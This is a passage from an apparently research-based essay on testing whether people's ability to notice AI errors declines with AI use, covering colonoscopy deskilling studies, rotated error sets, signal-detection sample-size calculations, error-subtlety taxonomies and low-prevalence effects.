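The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which come closest to error spotting. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result because Shen and Tamkin did not register it in advance, and 14 questions divided among three types can't have included many on debugging. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI did better because it ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

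Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping the comparison group away from AI even for an hour. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce in a study lasting months with people who use AI at work.

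### Growths that doctors find without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) conducted the contested study of colonoscopies, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They examined procedures at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect growths, counting only procedures that 19 experienced specialists performed without the AI.

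In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Sánchez gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The result depends on which growths the researchers count. Detection of advanced lesions, the growths most likely to become cancer, did not fall significantly, and neither did the average number of adenomas per procedure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

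For advanced lesions, there are two other explanations. These lesions are often larger, so a doctor whose attention has slipped may still see them. They are also rarer. If the doctors had found them in 6% of procedures at first, the same relative fall of about a fifth would have lowered the rate to 4.7%. With this many procedures, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, almost as large as the fall. The result for adenomas per procedure is harder to explain because that measure covers the same growths as the main result, although it also varies a lot from patient to patient.

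Critics also object that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The fall in detection remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which doctors find an adenoma. It differs from the detection rate used for error probes because nobody knows how many patients really had one. If 40% of the patients had an adenoma before the change, the doctors found one in 71% of those patients. If only 31.5% of the later patients had one, equally skilled doctors would have found adenomas in about 22.4% of procedures, which matches the observed rate. Planted errors avoid this problem because the testers know how many there are.

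In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They planned the comparison in advance and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

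| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so neither group shows a clear loss. The inexperienced doctors' rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3%, but much of the rise came from a change in who did the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the 476 late procedures. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, is close to 1.

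Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. A loss might therefore fade once doctors work without AI again. The minimum size of 5 millimetres could also matter, because it leaves out the smallest growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

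The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss either. For the experienced doctors, its interval excludes the Polish study's best estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but the Polish interval extends to 0.89, a smaller loss. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few late procedures, and the mix of patients changed. Their late procedures also came about 17 months after their early ones on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal".

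### Polyps and fake news are not AI errors

In the unaided tests, doctors looked for polyps and news readers looked for deliberately generated fake news, neither of which is a mistake an AI makes while trying to help. They also had no AI answer to defer to, whereas someone who checks AI output starts with a fluent answer and has to find a reason to doubt it. A person could stay good at spotting polyps or fake news and still become too willing to believe an assistant.

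Like error spotting, the tasks require people to notice that something is wrong without being told where to look. The results are therefore a reason to test whether error spotting declines after months of AI use, and they show some pitfalls in running such a test. They don't show how large any decline would be, or whether it would be as large for invented citations as for security flaws.

### Two sets of errors for the same people

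The change in Google's translation system showed how a difference in errors can look like a change in people's skill. But showing people the same errors twice doesn't solve this, because they may remember them. Trattner's evaluation protocol recommends preparing matched sets of errors and rotating them between people.

People who have never used AI might catch 60% of the errors in set A and 50% of those in set B. If everyone takes A first and B a year later, detection will fall by ten points even if nobody's skill has changed. If half take A first and half take B first, the expected average is 55% on both tests, so a lower average on the second reflects a change in the people or their circumstances.

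Trattner describes a study of his own that lacked this safeguard. In it, 552 adults practised judging health claims, and 474 of them returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new ones. Everyone judged the same claims at each stage, and every group had practised, so he couldn't tell whether anyone had become better or worse in absolute terms.

Rotation corrects the average for a group but not one person's score, because each person still gets one set first and the other second. To follow individuals, a researcher has to start with closely matched sets. Each error in one set needs a counterpart of the same kind in the other, so an omission is paired with an omission, and a misused citation with another on a similar subject. The researcher then has to check in a pilot that people catch the two errors in each pair at about the same rate. Shen and Tamkin tested five versions of their quiz,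 partly to check that each question had a suitable average score.

People can carry knowledge from one item to another even if no item appears twice. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, participants scrolled back and forth and worked out answers from the code in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. Trattner advises checking that later claims don't paraphrase earlier ones. Telling participants which errors they missed also teaches them what to look for, so Trattner would save corrections until after the last test, or treat them as part of the training if they must be given sooner.

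Taking a test gives people practice, so a comparison group has to take the same tests at the same times. Gan and Gan suggest introducing an AI tool to teams in random order. Teams still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison group, and every team gets it eventually. The researchers would regularly test everyone's skills with the tool unavailable. They would also record how much unaided work people still do, because someone who has the tool may keep practising without it.

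Trattner suggests testing people 7 to 14 days after they last use the AI, with later tests if the study is about professional use. This delay would help separate lasting changes from the short-lived effects that may have lowered scores in the news study.

### How many errors a test needs

Gan and Gan work out the precision of a test for a reader who catches 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.65. They use a standard approximation:

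(standard error of d′)² = *H*(1 − *H*) / (*W* × *h*²) + *F*(1 − *F*) / (*R* × *f*²)

*H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right cases. The values *h* and *f* are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(*H*) and z(*F*), here about 0.40 and 0.10. With 100 wrong and 100 right cases, the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.045. Their sum is about 0.06, and its square root gives a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.2 to 2.1.

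About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the right cases, because a reader with a false-alarm rate of 5% wrongly flags only about five of them. Increasing the number of right cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, while increasing the number of wrong cases to 400 lowers it only to 0.22. A researcher with limited time should therefore add right cases first, which also makes the test more like ordinary work.

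The difference in d′ between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than that of either test alone. In Gan and Gan's simulated organisation, one period's loss of skill would lower d′ by only about 0.12 and reduce the detection rate from 50% to about 45%. Two tests of this size could not detect such a loss in one person.

The same formula shows roughly how many judgments are needed. The numbers below give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant fall in d′ when the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

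| Fall in detection rate | Judgments of wrong items per test, with as many of right items | People needed if each judges 20 wrong and 20 right items per test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | About 6,000 | About 300 |
| 50% to 40% | About 1,500 | About 75 |
| 50% to 30% | About 350 | About 18 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are based on everyone losing the same amount of skill and all the errors being equally hard. If AI users and a comparison group both change over time, the study also has to estimate the change in each group, which requires even more people.

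Recruiting more people can't make up for a small set of errors, such as the ten major errors in Yamada's second translation. Trattner makes the same point about claims. A researcher could prepare several hundred errors and give each person a different selection, instead of showing 300 people the same 20.

Results for individuals are unreliable even in large studies. In the news study, each unaided test contained two new fake items, so one person's detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 13 of 91 procedures (14%) before using AI and 13 of 47 (28%) afterwards, but chance and a different mix of patients could easily account for the increase.

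Chance can also look like skill loss. People who do unusually well on a first test have often been lucky, so their scores tend to fall on the second. A researcher who retests only the best checkers could mistake this drop for skill loss. To estimate how much skill people keep, Gan and Gan recommend scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for chance in the other.

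## Ways of classifying how hard an error is to notice

A repeated test needs two sets of errors that are equally hard to notice, so the researcher has to grade the errors by difficulty. Several fields already classify errors in detail, but most of their categories describe an error's cause, form or harm, and very few record how often people notice it.

### What existing classifications sort by

Researchers who study language models often sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the text the model is working from, and extrinsic if it conflicts with the model's training data or with reality. For example, if an article reports that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, an AI summary stating that they rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination.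 Cossio also sorts hallucinations by cause, such as poor training data or a misleading prompt.

Neither scheme predicts whether a reader will notice the error. Someone who has just read the article would probably catch the false summary, but someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) object in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that such taxonomies classify the text and ignore its relationship to the reader. They developed a questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot's answers seem, and 193 people completed it. But they didn't establish which answers were right, so the scores can't show whether people noticed any errors.

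*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats plausibility, which depends on the reader, as separate from incorrectness. It also divides incorrect answers by whether rewording the question produces a correct one, but a reader who sees only one answer can't tell. Benchmarks for detecting hallucinations mostly use simpler labels. According to *Mycelium* (2026), some record only whether an error is present or how large it is, some record how the text relates to the evidence, and others list failures specific to one task.

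Translation graders typically call an error minor, major or critical depending on how badly it distorts the meaning or what harm it could do. Sarti and colleagues made a critical error by deleting "no" from a medical finding, yet half of the translators without highlights left the sentence unchanged. Gao and colleagues' survey classifies bugs by what is wrong with the code, such as broken syntax or a wrong result.

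In *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), radiologists sorted 1,170 errors from a Beijing hospital's quality records on radiology reports into five groups: errors of interpretation (26.5%), omissions or insertions (22.2%), conflicts between a report's findings and its conclusion (19.7%), wrong numbers (16.2%) and typing errors (15.4%). These shares don't show which errors people notice most easily, because the records contain only errors that somebody noticed. The omissions and insertions include a uterus reported in a male patient's scan, which few doctors would overlook, and findings that the radiologist left out, which a doctor who reads only the report may have no way of noticing.

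A few classifications account for how easily readers notice an error. According to *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), RAGTruth, a collection of language-model errors, labels both conflicts with a source and unsupported additions as "evident" or "subtle". These labels record the annotators' opinion of how subtle an error is. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often people found each error.

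In one study, researchers had an AI model describe photographs and told it to guess at unclear details so that it would make mistakes. Each faulty description they used had exactly one wrong word, and five volunteers each had 15 seconds to find it. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four volunteers found it, and elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took over 12 seconds. All five spotted the wrong word "cloudless" in one description, but only one spotted the error in a claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response to the boat claim took 2.3 seconds, so most volunteers seem to have accepted it without looking closely.

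Five people are too few to classify an error reliably, because the same error could easily count as obvious with one group of volunteers and elusive with another. If 60% of all readers would find an error, there is a 34% chance that at least four in a group of five will find it and a 32% chance that no more than two will.

### Severe errors, obvious and subtle

An error can do great harm and still be easy to overlook. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model plant errors in answers to difficult questions, many of them about programming. In one of their examples, the original answer clears old accounts out of a database with this command:

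```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'
```

The altered answer gives only `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account, but the surrounding sentence still describes the command as a way to clear out old accounts. The error is severe, and it is subtle for anyone who doesn't read database commands fluently.

Suppose the answer had instead explicitly advised the user to delete all accounts, including those of current customers. The harm would be the same, but almost everybody would object. A researcher who chooses errors only by severity could therefore end up with errors that everyone catches or errors that nobody does.

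### Five dimensions of subtlety

The cases suggest five properties that affect how hard an error is to notice. One is how far the error is from the truth. People noticed the major falsehoods about Napoleon and other subjects roughly twice as often as the minor ones, and four-point errors in the scores for teaching videos roughly twice as often as two-point errors. Distance is useful for classifying errors only where they have a natural scale.

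Surface flaws, such as clumsy wording or an unfilled placeholder, also help readers notice errors. The students who corrected ChatGPT's translation fixed every error of formatting and style but few of those in verb tense. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations. Of these, 58% recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. But participants could report only the hallucinations they recognised, so the survey leaves out any well-written ones they missed.

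Who can catch an error depends on the knowledge needed to notice it. Wrong cancer-risk estimates made early-stage trainees much less accurate but hardly affected advanced ones. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, describes software that mistranscribed an orthodontic instruction, changing at least 16 hours a day in a facemask to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably see the mistake at once, but a patient might not.

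How hard an error is to notice also depends on where the reader has to look to check it. The teachers in Greece needed only the page in front of them, while checking a citation requires a search, and some bugs appear only when somebody runs the code with an unusual input. When checking takes more effort, scores depend more on people's checking habits.

Finally, errors can be classified by whether the AI includes something wrong or omits something it should have included. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people flagged missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details.

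The table shows grades for errors from the cases on these dimensions. The grades are judgments based on descriptions of the errors, not measurements. The table omits fake news and bowel polyps because they aren't AI errors.

| Error | Distance from the truth | Surface signs | Knowledge needed | Where the check lies | Present or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon is 5 feet 4 | Small | None | His real height | Outside source | Present |
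| Napoleon is 7 feet 2 | Large | Absurd claim | General knowledge | Outside source, if needed | Present |
| "Turned to NeXT" translated as a change of jobs | No clear scale | None | English | Original text | Present |
| Cancer-risk estimate 33 to 80 points off | Large | None | Breast imaging | Patient's report | Present |
| Grade of 5 for work worth 8 | Three points out of ten | None | Counting | List on the page | Present |
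| Invented citation | No clear scale | Usually none | Little | Search for the title | Present |
| Code that doesn't check a number | No clear scale | None | How people misuse programs | Reading or running the code | Missing |
| Wrong colour for a turtle in a film | No clear scale | None | The film | The film | Present |
| Moral argument with a step left out | No clear scale | None | Little | The argument itself | Missing |

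Most of these errors differ in several columns, so comparing two rows can't show which dimension caused the difference in detection rates. To isolate one dimension, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the others the same, as Nahar and colleagues tried to do with distance from the truth.

### Something wrong or something missing

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error in five online visual search experiments. People looked at images of ten grey shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T. The other shapes looked more like an L because the crossbar was off-centre.

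The first experiment had no AI. In the other four, a simulated AI was supposed to draw a blue box around any T, and the researchers controlled when it made mistakes. The AI made a false alarm when it drew a box around an L in an image with no T, and a miss when it drew no box in an image with a T. The second experiment mixed the two types of error, while some groups in the third saw only one type.

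| Experiment | AI's accuracy | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, mixed errors | 70% | 94% | 66% |
| Second, mixed errors | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Second, mixed errors | 90% | 89% | 52% |
| Third, one type per group | 70% | 78% | 48% |
| Third, one type per group | 80% | 74% | 43% |
| Third, one type per group | 90% | 64% | 37% |

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited only workers with a strong record, which probably explains the higher rates. They also varied the mix of errors and the instructions in the remaining groups of the third experiment and throughout the fourth and fifth. People caught a larger share of false alarms than of misses in all 27 of those conditions.

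The difference between present and missing explains only part of the gap, because participants also have to search the whole image to catch a miss but check only one boxed shape to catch a false alarm. In the first experiment, people without AI found about 74% of the Ts, and their overall accuracy implies that they correctly judged about 90% of the images without one. That difference of about 16 points is roughly half the gap in the second experiment, though the comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different people.

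The AI seems to have made people worse at finding the Ts it missed. Participants in the second experiment found fewer than 70% of them at every level of AI accuracy, while people working unaided found 74%, despite having worse records.

Response times suggest that people overlooked false alarms and misses for different reasons. In the third experiment, participants who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't checked the box. When the AI missed a T, right and wrong answers took about equally long, which suggests that people who answered wrongly had looked for the T but didn't find it. In a study of skill loss, false alarms might therefore mainly show whether people still check, while misses would also show how well they search.

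Omissions are hard to notice partly because people don't know where to look. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some participants that the images without a T mattered most, which apparently led them to search the images without a box more carefully. When the AI was 70% accurate, these participants caught 51% of its misses, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. The advantage was smaller when the AI was more accurate.

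Evidence from written work supports the same conclusion, but less directly. O'Kane and colleagues conclude that omissions from clinical notes may be particularly difficult to identify, because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. Although omissions are probably harder to notice than invented sentences, they were less often severe in the figures O'Kane and colleagues report. Evaluators judged that 16.7% of omissions could cause major harm if nobody corrected them, compared with 44% of invented sentences.

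It isn't always clear whether an error is something wrong that was included or something necessary that was left out. The SQL injection flaw that Braz and colleagues planted is both a dangerous line of code and a missing safeguard. The unchecked number is also a missing safeguard, but it lacks the familiar pattern that helps reviewers recognise SQL injection.

### Noticing an error and blaming the AI

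People may judge an error harshly even if it is the kind they often overlook. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten photographs of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone a simulated AI had supposedly detected. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

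In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. In the second, false alarms such as a highlighted safety vest received 78.8 and hard-to-see misses received 65.3. So participants judged misses more harshly than false alarms, while Matzen and colleagues' participants caught misses less often than false alarms. The findings are compatible because these experiments measured blame and Matzen and colleagues measured detection.

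The railway participants probably noticed most of the errors. They saw each original photograph beside the highlighted one and explained every rating in writing. In the first experiment, they mentioned a miss in 62.7% of trials, and two-thirds of the sequences contained one. If all of these mentions were correct, participants reported a miss in about 94% of the sequences that had one. Most of the difference between the ratings for the two kinds of miss therefore seems to come from how much blame participants assigned to each kind rather than how often they noticed it.

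The danger to the missed person affected the ratings even more. For people who were hard to see, the average was 36.3 when they were on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 when they were far away and off the tracks, even though participants had been told that the AI couldn't judge danger. People in plain sight also tended to be closer to the train, so danger may partly explain why participants judged those misses more harshly. When Müller compared misses and false alarms in similar positions, misses got lower ratings only near the train.

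A study of error spotting shouldn't use people's ratings of the AI to measure whether they notice errors. If people became more forgiving after a year of AI use, their ratings would rise even if they still noticed every error. A researcher can separate noticing from forgiveness by asking people to point out what is wrong before asking how serious it is.

### Establishing how subtle an error is

The simplest way to grade an error is for the researcher to label it. Müller called a miss "plausible" if the missed person was harder to see than others in the same scene. A further analysis showed that some of these people were still fairly easy to see. Misses of those people received an average rating of 56.4, close to the rating for people in plain sight, so the label covered very different errors.

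In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) predicted how detectable three kinds of planted error would be in research papers. They expected typing errors to be detectable from spelling alone, reversed claims to require understanding, and absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", to be obvious from context. In tests with up to seven papers at a time, an AI model found nine of 12 absurd insertions but only six of 12 typing errors, the same as for reversed claims. The numbers are small and the detector was an AI model, so this doesn't show how human readers would do, but it illustrates that a reasonable difficulty label can be wrong.

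Independent experts can average out one researcher's mistakes, and they are well placed to judge how severe an error is or what knowledge is needed to spot it. But once they have been shown an error, they may find it hard to imagine missing it. They can also agree on an error's type without agreeing on how noticeable it is. The radiologists in Li and colleagues' study agreed well on the type of error (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they didn't rate how often other doctors would miss each one.

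A language model can rate thousands of errors cheaply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in answers and rate how hard each would be for a generic reader to spot, as low, medium or high. People checked 96 of the altered answers and confirmed that the change had made the answer wrong in 92% of the sample from programming, mathematics and similar questions, but in only 59% of the creative-writing sample. This check didn't test whether the difficulty ratings matched what readers notice. The model was also rating errors it had just written, so it had the correct version to compare them with.

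A pilot study gives stronger evidence than the other methods because it measures how often people notice each error instead of predicting it. The researcher mixes the errors with correct items, shows them to people without AI help or highlights, and records how many find each error. Participants should have to identify the error, as Pang and colleagues required, so that general suspicion doesn't count as detection.

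A pilot needs enough people to give a useful estimate of each error's detection rate. If 30 of 50 people find an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. To have 50 people judge each of 100 errors, the researcher would need 250 people if each person judged 20 errors.

The result applies only to people like those in the pilot. Suppose 80% of pharmacists catch the false advice about taking tetracycline with milk, but only 20% catch an invented citation in an article on sleep. Among librarians, the figures might be 15% and 70%, so neither error is harder for everyone. Detection also depends on time and tools. Pang and colleagues' detection rates are for people who had 15 seconds and the photograph in front of them, and someone with a minute might find many of the elusive errors.

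The pilot group's experience with AI can also affect the choice of errors. If using AI has already weakened the group's skill, its members will find the errors harder than people who have rarely used AI would. If a researcher then chooses errors that were of medium difficulty for the pilot group, people with less AI experience might catch nearly all of them.

Two errors with the same detection rate may require different abilities to notice. If 40% of reviewers notice an outdated encryption method and 40% notice a missing step in an argument, reviewers who lose technical knowledge might become worse at noticing only the first. The matched errors in a repeated test should therefore be similar on the five dimensions as well as in detection rate.

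## Why results with obvious errors may not carry over

After a year of using AI, people might catch nearly as many obvious errors as before but be much worse at catching plausible ones. This can happen even if they use a single skill to catch errors of every kind. A researcher who plants only obvious errors could therefore wrongly conclude that their skill hasn't declined.

### One loss of skill, three results

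In the signal detection model, suppose suspiciousness is measured in standard deviations, with the average correct item at 0. If correct items follow a bell curve and readers flag everything above a threshold of 1.0, they will flag 15.9% of correct items, which is the false-alarm rate.

The curve for wrong items lies further up the scale by a distance of d′, so:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.0)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table shows what happens if a year of relying on AI lowers d′ by 0.5 for each of three kinds of error and leaves the threshold unchanged.

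| Kind of error | d′ at first | Caught at first | Caught a year later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 3.0 | 97.7% | 93.3% | About 4 points |
| Plausible | 1.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | About 20 points |
| Very subtle | 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15 points |

Readers catch nearly all the obvious errors but miss most of the plausible ones. They flag very subtle errors no more often than correct items.

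Most tests and most AI systems' output contain a mix of obvious and plausible errors. If 90% of the errors in a test are obvious and 10% are plausible, the detection rate falls from 93.9% to 88.0%, about 6 points. If the mix at work is 20% obvious and 80% plausible, the detection rate there falls from 67.4% to 50.8%, about 17 points, so the test would greatly understate how many more errors people miss at work.

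In principle, reporting d′ for each kind of error solves this problem, because d′ falls by 0.5 in every row. But d′ is hard to measure when readers catch almost every error. Of 100 obvious errors, they miss about two at first and seven a year later, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the estimate a lot. Leaving aside uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, a researcher would need about three and a half times as many obvious errors as plausible ones to measure the fall in d′ equally precisely.

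Companies face a similar problem when they test whether staff can spot phishing, fraudulent emails that try to steal passwords or money. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes an eight-month randomised trial in which a healthcare organisation sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, 1.8% of employees fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Training reduced failures by only 1.7% on average. A slide from *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a Black Hat talk on the trial, reads "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

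Training could hardly have made a visible difference to how many people fell for the password email, because almost nobody did. But it made no difference for the harder vacation email either, so harder items don't guarantee that a change in skill will show up in the results.

A change can also appear only on the targets that are harder to see. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compares 12,214 colonoscopies done with AI and 5,390 done without it. Doctors found an adenoma in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without it, mainly because they found more of the smallest growths. They found advanced adenomas, which are often larger, in 5.6% of procedures with AI and 5.7% without it. A researcher who counted only advanced adenomas would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

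### Different errors call on different skills

The calculation assumes that d′ falls by the same amount for every kind of error. If AI use weakens only the knowledge needed to spot plausible errors, detection falls by about 2 points in the test and 16 points at work.

This could happen in legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check an invented citation or a misquoted source against the record. But nothing in a draft shows that the AI left out an important case, so the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. A lawyer who has let AI do the research for years might still catch every misquotation but no longer notice a missing case.

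AI reviewers also differ in which errors they catch. In Litvak's benchmark, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether people find omissions harder to spot than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or objective mistakes. Omissions were much harder to notice in the experiments with moral arguments and grey shapes, so the difference seems to depend on the task.

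Fan and Chang (2026) provide a closer test in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*. They randomly assigned Chinese undergraduates to four ways of writing reports, three of which used AI. After four rounds, 639 students looked for 12 planted errors in an AI-generated report without using AI themselves. The errors were four false or misused citations, four logical fallacies, and four conclusions that didn't match the evidence.

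Students who had spent the four rounds evaluating and revising AI drafts caught 61% of the errors. The other three groups, including the one that worked without AI, caught 51% to 53%. The first group's advantage did not differ significantly between the three kinds of error, which is some evidence that a result with one kind can hold for another. But Fan and Chang aimed for errors that 20% to 80% of people would catch, so their result doesn't extend to obvious ones. They also consider four errors of each kind too few for firm conclusions about any one kind.

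### Traces of planting

Airports routinely test their security screeners with software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' belongings and records how many the screeners catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse.

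Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners catch, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. Among threats inside bags, those that were harder to recognise also tended to look more realistic. If AI errors follow the same pattern, removing the artificial-looking ones will also make the test harder.

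Constructed errors in text can look artificial too, though the difference may be small. In *CLFEC* (2026), two annotators judged whether errors in Chinese professional writing looked natural. Each judged 71.5% of the constructed errors natural, compared with 89.5% of the real errors for the first annotator and 79.5% for the second. If calling an error artificial counts as detecting that it was constructed, d′ is only about 0.7 for the first annotator and 0.3 for the second. But they were judging style, and a reader who checks facts may notice other clues.

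### Errors are much more common in tests

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), three of the five AI-assisted writing tasks contained planted errors. Fan and Chang used a report of about 1,200 words with 12 errors, or about one per hundred words. Few people would encounter so many errors at work.

Laboratory visual search tasks typically include a target in half the images, whereas fewer than 1% of cancer screenings or airport bags contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

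*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The paper also cites studies in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

A rise in misses from 10% to 30% corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.75. If readers in the earlier calculation raise theirs from 1.0 to 1.75, their detection rate falls from 98% to 89% for obvious errors and from 60% to 31% for plausible ones. A test with too many errors would therefore overstate detection of plausible errors much more than detection of obvious ones.

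Making the errors rarer would also reduce the ceiling problem. With the threshold at 1.75, a loss of 0.5 in d′ lowers detection of obvious errors by about 12 percentage points instead of 4.

The effect of rarity may be weaker in ordinary AI use than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. People who check AI output seldom get that feedback. Effects also tended to be larger in smaller studies, which suggests that some studies with weaker results may never have been published.

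People also seem to adapt to rarity when they read. In the experiments in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants saw news feeds with either mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and faster ones, on whichever kind was less common. Naito (2026) adds in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers check less when errors are rare. Checking less would lower detection even if their threshold for flagging an error stayed the same.

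### What people do after a blatant error

A blatant error could also change how people treat the items that follow it. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reviews evidence that people may rely much less on an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake. A reader whose test begins with such an error might distrust every later answer, and so catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

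In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.161), although Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to discourage people more.

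The result is evidence against the idea that embarrassing failures reduce people's willingness to use a tool more than other failures do. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the estimate allows for a difference of 3 or 4 cents, slightly more than the effect of two more failures. Failures on easy diagrams also lowered people's expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, in line with earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy failures lowered bids more than five hard ones.

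The experiment also measured how much people were willing to pay, rather than whether they could spot errors. An AI's failure on an easy task may be hard to notice, but participants saw the result of every attempt and then a summary of the error rate, so they didn't have to find any mistakes themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a blatant error makes people read the next answer more carefully.

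*Warning people about the risk of AI error* likewise reports no evidence that people's willingness to follow an AI's recommendations depended on whether its errors were false positives or false negatives. The participants were not medical experts, and the medical task was simulated.

Planted targets can also influence what people look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for a rare T or O among Ls and Qs. In some blocks, the researchers added trials that always contained a target and afterwards showed people where it was. When the target in all these extra trials was the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other one. Searching for letters is much simpler than checking an AI's answer, but a test full of wrong dates might teach people to look for wrong dates.

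### What obvious errors are good for

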